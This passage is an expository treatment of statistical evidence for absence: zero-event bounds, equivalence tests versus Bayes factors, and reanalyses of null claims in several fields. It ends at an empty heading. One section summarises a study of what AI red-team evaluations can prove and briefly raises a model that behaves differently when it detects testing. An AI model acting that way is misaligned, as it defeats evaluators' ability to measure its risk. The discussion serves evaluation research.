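In one of their simulated settings, models distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score's standard deviation between runs is 0.01, and there are 10,000 test images of each kind. With two runs per method, the standard error of the difference between methods is about 0.0106. Using ten times as many images would lower it only to 0.0101, but adding two runs per method would lower it to 0.0075.

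Ignoring the variation between runs can badly mislead researchers. In settings with this much variation, Knopov and Shvai calculated 95% intervals by resampling only the test items, and the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

They developed the method after a real comparison failed to show equivalence. Knopov had trained image models twice with each of two training methods and found average scores within 0.006 of each other. With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. Simulations based on the variation between those four runs showed that the test would have passed only about 3% of the time even if the training methods were identical. Knopov would have needed about 12 runs per training method for 80% power.

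That figure is very uncertain, because four runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. The 95% interval for the required number of runs is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise researchers who do a small pilot study to plan with an upper limit for the variance instead of the best estimate. If researchers use the same test for all the models, the result applies only to that test, however many runs they do, and one method may still do better on another test.

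### No events in *n* trials

Sometimes the claim is that an event never happens, and the data consist of trials in which it did not. The upper limit on the event's probability then depends only on the number of trials and the chosen confidence level, so no standard deviation is needed.

Suppose that the event happens with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no events in *n* trials is (1 - *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, since at any higher rate a clean record would be rarer still. Solving (1 - *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

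upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*)

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule of three (1983) approximates this. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3.00, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 - *p* is close to -*p*, so the equation becomes *np* = 3, or *p* = 3/*n*.

| Trials without an event | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
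| 13,000 | 0.0230% | 0.0231% |

To bound a rate at one in a million, researchers need about three million trials without a single event. They should also consider the study's power, which here is the probability that no event occurs in those trials. If the true rate is one in ten million, that probability is about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, at least one event occurs, and even one raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

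Treating an upper limit as a best estimate can do harm. *The First Positive* considers a test for a very rare condition that has given no false positives in 13,000 cases. Someone who tests positive has a 1.7% chance of having the condition if the false-positive rate is at its upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and a 100% chance if the rate is zero. A doctor who used the upper limit to be careful would dismiss almost every positive result, including true positives.

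*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis for such decisions, with a prior distribution based on existing knowledge of the event. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After no events in 520 trials, a prior that gives equal weight to every rate leads to an average estimate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, leads to 0.10%. A prior based on real knowledge avoids this arbitrary choice, but critics can dispute the knowledge. The 95% limit needs no prior, so it is the better number for a public claim about how often something can happen.

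### Searches that can miss

The upper limit is valid only if researchers notice every event. If they notice only a fraction, the limit applies only to noticed events, and they have to divide it by the detection rate to get a limit for all events. With no events seen in 520 trials and a detection rate of 50%, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 1.15%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a more general case. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one attempt succeeds if the model is high-risk, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds if the model's risk is acceptable. The second probability is usually above zero, because an acceptable model may still misbehave occasionally and a scorer may mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If *n* independent attempts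 all fail, the odds that the model is high-risk change by a factor of

((1 - *q*₁) ÷ (1 - *q*₀))ⁿ

The ratio divides the chance that an attempt fails on a high-risk model by the chance that it fails on an acceptable one. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio from the example of the cabin without bear tracks, multiplied over many searches.

If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, the fraction is 1 no matter how many attempts the testers make. A method that succeeds 90% of the time on both dangerous and acceptable models therefore gives no information when it fails. Testers who report only how often their attacks work are reporting *q*₁, but readers also need *q*₀.

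| Search that finds nothing | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Attempts | Odds of high risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 |
| Fixed list of prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 0.07 |
| Expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Expert campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| Expert campaign | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

Kaur chose the campaign rates to illustrate the formula and did not base them on measurements. They show how much a discriminating method helps, since one failed campaign of the better kind is as informative as about 4,400 failed prompts at the rates in the top row.

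The top two rows also show that a clean record means less when the harm is rarer. Even a high-risk model would rarely misbehave in 520 attempts if its rate were 0.1%. To divide the odds of high risk by 10, testers need 458 clean prompts when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but about 46,000 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%. (Kaur also reviews how existing test suites compare with such requirements.)

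How far the odds should fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The odds of high risk then have to fall to 1 to 100 before release is the better choice. That takes 915 clean prompts at the higher pair of rates and about 92,000 at the lower pair.

In practice, the hard part is estimating *q*₁ and *q*₀. Testers can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, for example by trying the method on a model known to have the harmful capability, and some audits have measured detection rates with planted behaviours. To estimate *q*₀, they need models known to be acceptable, which are harder to find. If they can set an upper limit on *q*₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious answer.

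### Independence, sampling and the detector

All these formulas multiply probabilities across trials, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose 520 prompts form 52 families of ten. If the ten were perfect copies, there would be only 52 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. If the correlation within families were only 0.1, a standard correction would reduce the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 and give a limit of about 1.1%. Kaur considers this correction a rough guide and prefers to model the clustering directly, which here gives about 0.8%.

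Trials are even easier to miscount when testers adapt as they go. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the one before, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

The trials also have to resemble the situations that the claim is about. A drug that caused no seizures in 300 adults may still cause them in children, and testing more adults would not reveal it. Kaur makes the general point that a system can have a nearly perfect test record and still fail nearly every time in use, if it fails only in situations that the test almost never includes but real use almost always does. Testers sometimes choose unusually difficult cases to make failures easier to find. A clean record on such cases bounds the failure rate in ordinary use only if the ordinary cases are easier.

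Finally, a person or a detector has to recognise the event when it happens. A positive control can also estimate how often they do. If a detector finds all of 20 known cases, the exact formula for zero events applies to its misses, and the detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Dividing by 0.86 raises the upper limit for 520 clean trials to 0.67%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

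The known cases must also be as hard to detect as the unknown ones. Kaur's main worry is a model that behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A detection rate estimated from a reference model that does not do this would be too high. If the true detection rate for the model under test were 10%, the same 520 clean trials would bound its rate of harmful behaviour only at 5.7%.

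## Simulations that compare the methods

The methods can disagree about the same data. With a margin of 0.4, the smaller example study had an interval-null Bayes factor above 3, although no result could have made it pass an equivalence test. Real data cannot settle such a disagreement, because the true difference is unknown. In a simulation, researchers choose the true difference, generate thousands of studies from it, and apply each method to every study. A declaration of equivalence is correct if the true difference is inside the margin and false if it is on or outside it. When the true difference is inside, the share of studies in which a method declares equivalence is that method's power to show equivalence.

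False declarations of absence are most frequent when the true difference is exactly at the margin, since that is the smallest difference that still counts as too large. The error rate there is therefore the method's maximum, and researchers compare it with the method's power when the true difference is zero.

### More power and more false declarations

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared three methods: TOST at the 5% level, a 95% credible interval that has to fit inside the margin, and an interval-null Bayes factor with a threshold of 3 or 10. They considered two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 people each, margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and true differences from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. The two Bayesian methods used Cauchy priors with scales of about 0.35, 0.71 (the usual software default) and 1.41.

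In the smaller samples, TOST and the credible interval never led to a declaration of equivalence. Linde and colleagues concluded that these two methods generally need more than 250 people per group to be useful with margins of 0.2 or 0.3, and more with smaller margins. The Bayes factor could distinguish negligible differences from larger ones to some extent even in small samples. It had more power, but the researchers acknowledge in *Preprint*, their summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, that it also produced more false declarations. They still recommended it, especially for studies that cannot recruit many people.

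The result for TOST follows from the width of the confidence interval. With a standard deviation of 1, the 90% interval can fit inside a margin of 0.3 only if each group has more than 60 people. The minimum is about 135 for a margin of 0.2 and about 540 for 0.1, which is more than the largest sample in the comparison. With 250 people per group and a true difference of zero, TOST has about a 45% chance of passing at a margin of 0.2 and a 91% chance at 0.3.

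The trade-off is easiest to see at a single sample size. For a study as large as the larger example study (100 people per group), with a margin of 0.3, a known standard deviation and the default prior, the approximate rates are:

| Rule for declaring equivalence | False declarations, true difference 0.3 | Correct declarations, true difference 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval inside the margin | 2% | 19% |
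| TOST at the 5% level | 5% | 37% |
| Bayes factor of at least 10 | 26% | 86% |
| Bayes factor of at least 3 | 55% | 97% |

Power and the rate of false declarations both increase with each row down the table. These rates alone do not show whether the Bayes factor uses the data better or whether its usual thresholds are more lenient.

### The rerun with equal error rates

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the thresholds were responsible. In response to an early online version of the article, they repeated the whole simulation, with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior. This time they calibrated the Bayesian methods. For each sample size, margin and prior, they adjusted the required Bayes factor, or the probability covered by the credible interval, until exactly 5% of studies with a true difference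 at the margin led to a declaration of equivalence.

They also added a second frequentist test, called the optimal test. Researchers using it declare equivalence when the observed difference is so close to zero that only 5% of studies would find one as close if the true difference were at the equivalence margin.

After calibration, the Bayes factor, the credible interval and the optimal test had almost identical power in every scenario where calibration was possible, and the width of the prior no longer made a visible difference. TOST had less power than the others when the sample or the margin was small, and about the same otherwise. With 100 people per group, a margin of 0.3 and the default prior, a 5% error rate required a Bayes factor of at least 58.1, or a credible interval of 91.3% instead of 95%. At those settings, all the methods would correctly declare equivalence in slightly under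 40% of studies with a true difference of zero.

This is because, for a given sample size, margin and prior, each method's result depends only on the observed difference and the observed standard deviation. Each method declares equivalence when the observed difference is close enough to zero, and changing the method's threshold mostly changes how close it must be. Campbell and Gustafson also did the reverse, choosing error rates for the optimal test to match a Bayes factor threshold of 3 or 10, and again the two methods had almost the same power.

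Even with calibration, the smallest studies can contribute little. With 50 people per group and a margin of 0.1, the optimal test declares equivalence in 5% of studies when the true difference is on the margin and in about 5.7% when it is zero. This is only slightly better than TOST, which never declares equivalence in this setting. A method that ignored the data and declared equivalence at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. Hait's minimax result implies that no other method could do much better than the optimal test.

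Campbell and Gustafson recommend the optimal test over TOST for very small samples. But a study can pass the optimal test however imprecise it is, as long as its observed difference is close enough to zero. Schuirmann disliked the same feature in Hauck and Anderson's procedure. With a margin of 0.4, even the smaller example study would have passed if its observed difference had been 0.04 instead of 0.05. The test's 5% error rate is correct, but few readers would accept such a study as support for absence.

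### Does anyone calibrate?

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. Their original comparison had used typical thresholds. A psychologist who calculates an interval-null Bayes factor will normally compare it with 3 or 10, and is unlikely to run a simulation to find that the threshold should be 58.1.

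This is a fair description of practice, but it weakens their recommendation as much as it supports it, because researchers who use thresholds of 3 and 10 also get the error rates that come with them. Campbell and Gustafson point out that in Linde and colleagues' own results, with a margin of 0.1, false declarations could exceed 60% at both thresholds. A method that is wrong so often is poorly suited to supporting a claim of absence to a sceptical audience.

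Rates this high are possible because the Bayes factor measures only how much the data change the odds. The widest of the three priors puts only about 4.5% of its weight inside a margin of 0.1. Someone who believed that prior and obtained a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of equivalence should put the probability of a negligible difference at only about 32%.

Campbell and Gustafson mention that sports medicine researchers widely adopted magnitude-based inference, a method hardly anyone used elsewhere, without knowing its error rates. Statisticians later worked out how it behaved and advised researchers to abandon it, but by then it had led to many wrong conclusions.

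### Keeping "undecided" separate

Both simulations recorded only whether a method declared equivalence. They did not separate results that support a difference large enough to matter from undecided results, where the Bayes factor falls between its two thresholds or the interval crosses one of the limits.

Göppert, Meyen and Franz repeated the simulations with all three outcomes in a 2023 conference poster, *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*. They confirmed that the Bayes factor had more power to detect equivalence and that adjusting the other methods' thresholds could offset this advantage. They also found that the Bayes factor was undecided more often when the true difference was outside the margin than when it was inside, which biased the method as a whole towards equivalence. The earlier comparisons could not have revealed this. Changing the thresholds symmetrically, say from 3 and 1/3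 to 10 and 1/10, did not remove the bias. Credible and confidence intervals did not show this bias.

The poster's abstract gives no figures, but the case from the table shows how the bias arises. With 100 people per group, a margin of 0.3 and the default prior, the outcomes depend on the observed difference (in either direction) roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Bayes factor, thresholds 3 and 1/3 | 90% confidence interval |
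|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | below 0.32 | below 0.07 |
| Undecided | 0.32 to 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Different | above 0.50 | above 0.53 |

With the confidence interval, a study is undecided when the observed difference falls in a range centred on the margin. With the Bayes factor, that range lies entirely beyond the margin, so an observed difference of 0.31 counts as support for equivalence even though it is too large to be negligible. If the true difference is exactly 0.3, about 55% of studies will end in "equivalent" and 8% in "different" with the Bayes factor, compared with about 5% each with the confidence interval.

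Symmetrical thresholds cannot correct this tilt because they are centred on a Bayes factor of 1, which here occurs at an observed difference of about 0.41. A difference of that size leaves the prior odds unchanged, and the default prior puts only about 26% of its weight inside the margin. Researchers could remove the tilt by setting a higher threshold for equivalence than for a difference, but the right pair of thresholds would depend on the prior and the margin.

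Göppert and colleagues later generalized this comparison. For a given sample size, they find the most likely outcome for each possible true difference, which extends a power calculation to tests with more than two outcomes. They called the resulting ranges "regions of support" in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024), and later "regions of decision" in *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*. Both versions repeat the finding of bias and suggest that interval methods may be preferable.

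In the example, the Bayes factor's most likely result is "equivalent" for any true difference up to about 0.34, which is past the margin. The confidence interval avoids this bias, but its most likely result is "undecided" even if the true difference is zero, so a researcher with 100 people per group would usually reach no conclusion at this margin.

### Thresholds and the meaning of evidence

The dispute over power is mostly settled. At a fixed sample size and margin, the Bayes factor has more power because its usual thresholds allow more false declarations of absence. A researcher willing to accept those can get the same power from a frequentist test. Apart from TOST's known weakness in small samples, nobody has shown that one method gets noticeably more information from the same data than another.

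What remains is a disagreement about what a threshold should achieve. Users of TOST want a limit on false declarations that holds whatever the true difference is. A Bayes factor can instead minimise the average cost of mistakes over all the true differences that the prior allows. Campbell and Gustafson give the threshold that does this:

required Bayes factor = *k* × (1 - *q*) ÷ *q*

where *q* is the prior probability of equivalence and *k* is how many times worse a false declaration is than a missed one. In the example, *q* is about 0.26, so if both mistakes are equally bad the threshold should be 2.9. The conventional threshold of 3 is then almost exactly right. The calibrated threshold of 58.1 would suit someone who considers a false declaration about 20 times as bad as a missed one. A drug regulator might well think so, while a laboratory choosing which of many ideas to drop might not.

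It is hard to think of a treatment for which anyone would believe the prior that results from setting *q*, the prior probability of equivalence, to 50% instead of deriving it from the Cauchy prior, as a defender of the Bayes factor might suggest. With a margin of 0.3, a true difference just inside the margin would have to be about three times as probable beforehand as one just outside it. With a margin of 0.1 and the widest prior, it would have to be about 21 times as probable.

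The difference between the two aims is clearest when the sample size changes. In the rerun, the Bayes factor needed for a 5% error rate ranged from 4.0 to 196.2 and rose as samples grew. A researcher who always requires a Bayes factor of 10 therefore has a different error rate in every study, which is a fault if the aim is to limit errors but correct if the aim is to minimise average loss. Campbell and Gustafson remark that the only reliable way to tell a frequentist from a Bayesian is to watch how the person treats two samples of different sizes.

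Bayesians also disagree among themselves. Kelter (2025), in *On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk*, notes that the credible-interval rule had lacked the kind of justification that the Bayes factor has, and provides one for large samples. The rule minimises a loss that grows with the width of the interval and includes penalties, such as one for missing the true effect. This justification is less independent of the rule than it sounds, because the penalty for accepting equivalence depends on whether the interval, rather than the true effect, is inside the margin, and anyone who adopts that penalty has already accepted most of the rule.

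When a researcher publicly claims that an effect is negligible, readers can rely on the limit on false declarations without sharing the researcher's prior, just as they can with the upper limit for zero events. Patra and Jha point out that Bayesian probabilities are guaranteed only to be consistent with the model and prior behind them.

### What the simulations take for granted

The simulated data met the methods' assumptions: outcomes were normally distributed, people were independent of one another, and the sample size was fixed in advance. Real studies often break these conditions, and calibration does not protect against that. Suppose the school district gives its reading app to ten whole classes of 25 pupils and compares them with ten other classes of the same size, where scores within a class have a correlation of 0.1. If the analyst treats the 500 pupils as independent and uses a margin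 of 0.3, TOST's rate of false declarations rises from 5% to about 18%.

Patra and Jha warn that, for some widely used default priors, repeatedly checking a Bayes factor and stopping when it looks good can raise the rate of false alarms, although many researchers believe this practice is acceptable. None of these comparisons tested for this effect.

A simulation also counts a declaration as correct whenever the true difference is inside the margin, whether or not the margin makes sense. The district considers a gain of 0.2 worth paying for. If an analyst used a margin of 0.3 with 500 pupils per group, and the app raised scores by 0.2, TOST would declare the gain negligible about 47% of the time. The simulation would count these declarations as correct, even though the district would lose a useful app.

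Each error rate applies to one true difference. The share of published absence claims that are wrong also depends on how often researchers study negligible versus large effects and on which results they publish, both of which a simulation can only assume.

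## Reanalyses of published null claims

For published results, unlike simulated ones, nobody knows the true difference. Researchers can still take the estimate and standard error behind a claim of "no effect" and check whether an equivalence test or a Bayes factor supports the claim.

### How often researchers read non-significance as absence

Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that each mentioned a non-significant result of their own. The articles came from ten journals and were published in 2009, 2015 or 2021. They estimate that 81% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, with a 95% interval from 76% to 85%. About 58% made the claim about people in general ("men and women do not differ") and not only about the participants. Only about 5% discussed in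 any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect, and no article stated a smallest effect size of interest.

The 81% depends on debatable coding decisions. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers coded the one they thought best showed its authors' understanding, which was very often the faulty one. They also generally counted "X did not predict Y" as a claim of absence, although some readers would take it as a plain report of the test. Two coders agreed on whether a statement was a misreading only 79% of the time, and the two lead researchers settled the rest by discussion. But earlier surveys of psychology journals, which mostly used stricter rules, found rates between 38% and 72%.

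The estimated rate was 82% in 2009 and 78% in 2021. The difference was not significant, and the interval for the odds ratio (0.48 to 1.28) is compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to a rise of about a quarter. Murphy and colleagues avoid the mistake they are studying by writing that they did not find a change and may have had too little data to see one.

Medical journals have warned for longer against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, but Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found much the same habit in them. They reviewed 50 trials published in four leading journals between 2017 and 2020, all with a non-significant main result. In 28 of the abstracts, the conclusion was that the treatments did not differ. Another 19 stressed the lack of statistical significance, and only one acknowledged uncertainty.

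One of their examples is ORBITA, a trial of a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries, in 230 patients with angina. Patients who had the procedure could exercise 16.6 seconds longer than those who had a placebo procedure, with a 95% interval from -8.9 to 42.0 seconds. According to the abstract, the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside the interval. A one-sided test against 30 seconds gives a p-value of about 0.15.

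### Null claims in leading economics journals

These surveys examined wording, so they do not show how many of the claims a suitable test of the data would have supported. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, the largest attempt to find out, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 null claims from the abstracts of 158 articles published from 2020 to 2023 in the five most prestigious economics journals. Almost 73% were flat statements that did not mention statistical significance, the size of the estimates or a lack of evidence. For example, one abstract reports that weaker economics students gain when a university sorts tutorial groups by ability, and adds that "High-ability students are unaffected."

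Fitzgerald was able to reproduce the results behind 135 of the claims, in 81 articles, from public data. Most of these claims rest on several estimates, for a total of 876. Fitzgerald converted each estimate to two common scales, standard deviations of the outcome and the partial correlation. The partial correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how strongly two variables are related after adjustment for the other variables in the model. Fitzgerald set the margins at Cohen's benchmarks for a small effect, which are 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.1.

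An estimate fails if its 90% confidence interval extends beyond the margin. Fitzgerald calculated the share of estimates that failed for each claim and then averaged the shares, so that a claim with 50 estimates counted as much as a claim with one. If 20% of the estimates fail for one claim, 100% for another and 0% for a third, the failure rate is 40%. Averaging by article instead, or giving every article equal weight, changes the results by less than 2.5 percentage points.

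| | Margin of 0.2 standard deviations | Margin of 0.1 in partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 36–39% | 61–63% |
| Failure rate with all estimates pooled | over 39% | over 69% |
| Researchers' median forecast | 35% | 38% |
| Median rate that researchers would accept | 11% | 13% |

The headline range of 36–63% joins results from two different scales and is not a margin of error around one number. The latest version of *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* keeps the range and describes it as the share of estimates behind the average null claim. The pooled rates in Fitzgerald's September 2025 slides are somewhat higher.

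The forecasts come from 62 researchers who answered an online survey in the spring of 2024. Fitzgerald excluded anyone who already knew the results. The respondents expected about three times as many failures as they considered acceptable. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for the first margin and far too low for the second.

### Imprecise data and the choice of scale

Most of the failures come from imprecise estimates rather than large ones. Half of the estimates are no larger than 0.036 standard deviations. But a quarter have a standard error of 0.13 or more, so their 90% intervals extend at least 0.21 to each side. These intervals would not fit inside a margin of 0.2 even if the estimates were zero.

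The higher failure rate on the correlation scale is less convincing. Near zero, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 1 divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the model's error. When a study samples whole villages or schools, analysts usually base this number on the villages or schools rather than on individual people. The median model in the sample has 3,558 observations but only 180 degrees of freedom. With 180 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 0.12 to each side of the estimate, so at least half of the estimates were bound to fail at 0.1, whatever their values.

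The number of groups often understates how much information a study contains. In the earlier example of a reading app tested in 20 school classes, the 500 pupils provide about as much information as 147 independent pupils, but the conversion to a partial correlation would be based on only about 19 degrees of freedom. Part of the 61–63% therefore comes from the conversion, and the lower figure of 36–39% is safer.

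The margin of 0.2 standard deviations is also arguably more lenient than the margin of 0.1 for partial correlations. For comparison, Fitzgerald lists ten effects from well-known economics articles, such as the effect of industrial robots on employment in the United States and of cash payments on school attendance in Morocco. Five are smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, but only one is below 0.1 as a partial correlation.

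### Replicating null results in cancer research

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments from published cancer papers and treated 15 of the original effects as null results. By one of its criteria, a null result was successfully replicated if both the original result and the repeat were non-significant. Of the 15 effects, 11 met this criterion.

If two non-significant results count as confirmation that there is no effect, small studies are more likely than large ones to "confirm" an absence that isn't real. When the true difference is 0.4 standard deviations, two teams that each test 20 people per group have a 59% chance of both getting a non-significant result. With 100 people per group, the chance is 4%.

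In *Replication of null results* (2024), Samuel Pawel and three colleagues reanalysed the 15 pairs of studies with methods that can support absence. They again required both studies in a pair to succeed:

| Criterion for both studies | Pairs that met it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test not significant | 11 |
| TOST significant with a margin of 0.74 standard deviations | 4 |
| BF01 above 3 | 1 |

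The margin comes from a textbook, where it is described as liberal. If the true effect is outside the margin, the chance that two independent studies both pass the equivalence test is at most 0.25% (5% of 5%). The non-significance rule does not guarantee a low error rate in this case.

For the Bayes factor, Pawel and colleagues used a prior that carries as much information as a single observation, which for a difference between two equal groups is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Such a wide prior makes it easy to favour an effect of zero, but BF01 still cannot exceed the square root of one plus the total sample size, so an experiment with fewer than eight animals cannot reach 3 whatever it finds.

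Two of the pairs show how much information the non-significance rule leaves out. One began with an experiment by Dawson and colleagues on a treatment for leukaemia, and the other with an experiment by Goetz and colleagues on how a protein in the tissue around tumours helps them spread. All four results were non-significant, so both pairs counted as successes.

| | TOST p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
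| Dawson, original | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Dawson, replication | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| Goetz, original | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| Goetz, replication | 0.04 | 4.1 |

In the Dawson pair, both estimates were large and lay outside even the liberal margin. They were non-significant only because the samples were tiny, and the Bayes factors slightly favored an effect. The Goetz studies had larger samples and estimates closer to zero. They were the only pair to pass the Bayes factor test, but they narrowly failed the equivalence test because the original study's p-value was 0.06. None of the 15 pairs therefore passed both tests, although Pawel and colleagues rightly advise against giving much weight to whether a p-value falls just above or below 0.05.

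### Where the two tests disagree

The disagreement is sharper for three effects from a paper by Lin and colleagues on how the protein c-Myc amplifies gene activity, where the equivalence test supported absence and the Bayes factor did not. The samples were very large for the project, with 514 observations in the original study and 1,153 in the replication. Two of the three original effects were statistically significant, but Lin and colleagues had interpreted them as null.

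The equivalence test and the Bayes factor can disagree because only the Bayes factor concerns an effect of exactly zero. Suppose that a study with 1,153 observations in two equal groups finds a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The study passes the equivalence test because the 90% interval, 0.10 to 0.30, is well within the margin of 0.74. But the estimate is 3.4 standard errors from zero, and the Bayes factor is about 9 to 1 against an effect of exactly zero. This is not Lindley's paradox, since the ordinary significance test and the Bayes factor both count against zero. The two results are compatible because the effect is probably real and smaller than 0.74. Neither result shows whether an effect of 0.2 matters to a cancer biologist.

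Most of the passes on the equivalence test came from these three effects. Among the other 12, only one pair passed. This is unsurprising because the project chose its sample sizes for ordinary tests. A single study needs about 32 animals per group to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.74 if the true effect is zero, according to the formula for planning an equivalence test. Two such studies would both pass only 64% of the time.

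Pawel and colleagues also examined four original null results and their replications from projects in psychology and experimental philosophy. Only one pair passed the equivalence test, but most of the Bayes factors gave some support to an effect of zero, perhaps because studies in these fields are larger. Four pairs are too few to say much about either field. In *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, Aczel and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed a broader sample of non-significant findings, taken from the 2015 abstracts of three psychology journals. Fewer than 5% had a BF01 above 10, but that threshold is demanding. With the usual default prior, a study needs about 250 people per group to reach it, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

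### Objections to the margins

Both reanalyses used margins that were chosen after the data had been collected and that the original researchers had never agreed to. A critic could suspect that the margins were so narrow that sound claims failed.

The results at other margins make this unlikely. Pawel and colleagues found that fewer than half of the cancer pairs succeed at any margin up to 1 standard deviation, and that matching the original 11 successes takes a margin of more than 2 standard deviations. In economics, Fitzgerald would have needed a margin of 0.62 standard deviations, or a partial correlation of 0.32, to lower the failure rate to what the surveyed researchers would accept. A partial correlation of 0.32 is larger than nearly three quarters of the effects that economists publish. Reporting the whole range of margins also partly addresses the objection of Koobs and Koning, who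 doubt that researchers should reduce such problems to a test against one margin.

A more serious objection is that a benchmark ignores what each study is about. Fitzgerald accepts this for individual claims and defends benchmarks only for judging a whole literature. In the article on tutorial groups, the abstract presents a gain of 0.19 standard deviations for weaker students as important, but with precise enough data, a test at 0.2 would class it as negligible. Some estimates that passed may therefore hide effects that matter, while some that failed may concern outcomes for which even 0.3 would be trivial. The failure rates cannot show how many claims would pass with a margin suited to their subject.

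Fitzgerald proposes that researchers in future studies ask independent experts, or the people a decision affects, for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and use the median answer as the margin. Registering a margin in advance is not enough, because a researcher who wants to find no effect can register one that is too wide.

### Whether the effects exist

A treatment may have no effect even if its estimate fails an equivalence test. But the reanalyses are good evidence that researchers in leading journals regularly state that something is absent when their data could not have shown that.

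Fitzgerald goes further and concludes that economists wrongly dismiss so many meaningful relationships that the rate of type II errors is unacceptably high. The failure rates alone do not show this, because they measure how often claims lack adequate support. Some of those claims are presumably true, and how many depends on how often economists study effects large enough to matter.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, reanalysed 169 non-significant main results from 130 articles on clinical trials. For each result, they compared how well the data fitted no effect with how well the data fitted the benefit that the trial's researchers had specified in advance. The data favoured no effect in 91% of cases, and by more than 10 to 1 in 69%.

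The alternative in that comparison, however, was the effect the researchers had planned for, which is often optimistic. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) analysed 23,551 trials in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* and estimated that the great majority had far less power to detect the actual effects than the 80% or 90% planned. They conclude that non-significant results often correspond to important effects.

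Both findings can be true of the same trial. In the larger example study, the data favour zero over a difference of 0.5 by 148 to 1, but over a difference of 0.2 by only about 1.6 to 1. Researchers who had hoped for 0.5 could fairly report strong evidence against a benefit of that size, but a patient who would be glad of 0.2 would have learned almost nothing from the trial.

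## Absence claims from cohort studies and physics searches

Most published null claims that failed in reanalysis rested on imprecise data. Epidemiologists who study vaccines often have data on whole countries, and physicists who search for dark matter routinely report the largest signal consistent with their data. For both groups, imprecision is a smaller problem than bias, scope and wording.

### Measles vaccination and autism

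In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Anders Hviid and colleagues used Denmark's national registers of vaccinations and diagnoses to follow 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, from their first birthday until August 2013. They compared children who had received the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with children who had not. Doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of the children, or about 130 new diagnoses per 100,000 children per year (HealthDay News, 2019).

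Hviid and colleagues' main result is a hazard ratio of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The hazard ratio is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among comparable unvaccinated children. The interval excludes an increase of more than 2%. About 1% of the children received a diagnosis during the study, so a 2% increase would mean about 2 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children.

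The researchers' own wording was less careful because it left out the 2% bound. They wrote that the study "strongly supports that MMR vaccination does not increase the risk for autism", as quoted in WHYY's *A large study provides more evidence that MMR vaccines don’t cause autism*.

That figure is also partly due to luck, because the estimate happened to fall below 1. If it had been exactly 1, an equally precise study would have ruled out only increases above about 10%. The precision depends on the small unvaccinated group, since nearly all Danish children get the vaccine. Judging by the width of the interval, that group had about 500 diagnoses.

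### What the interval leaves out

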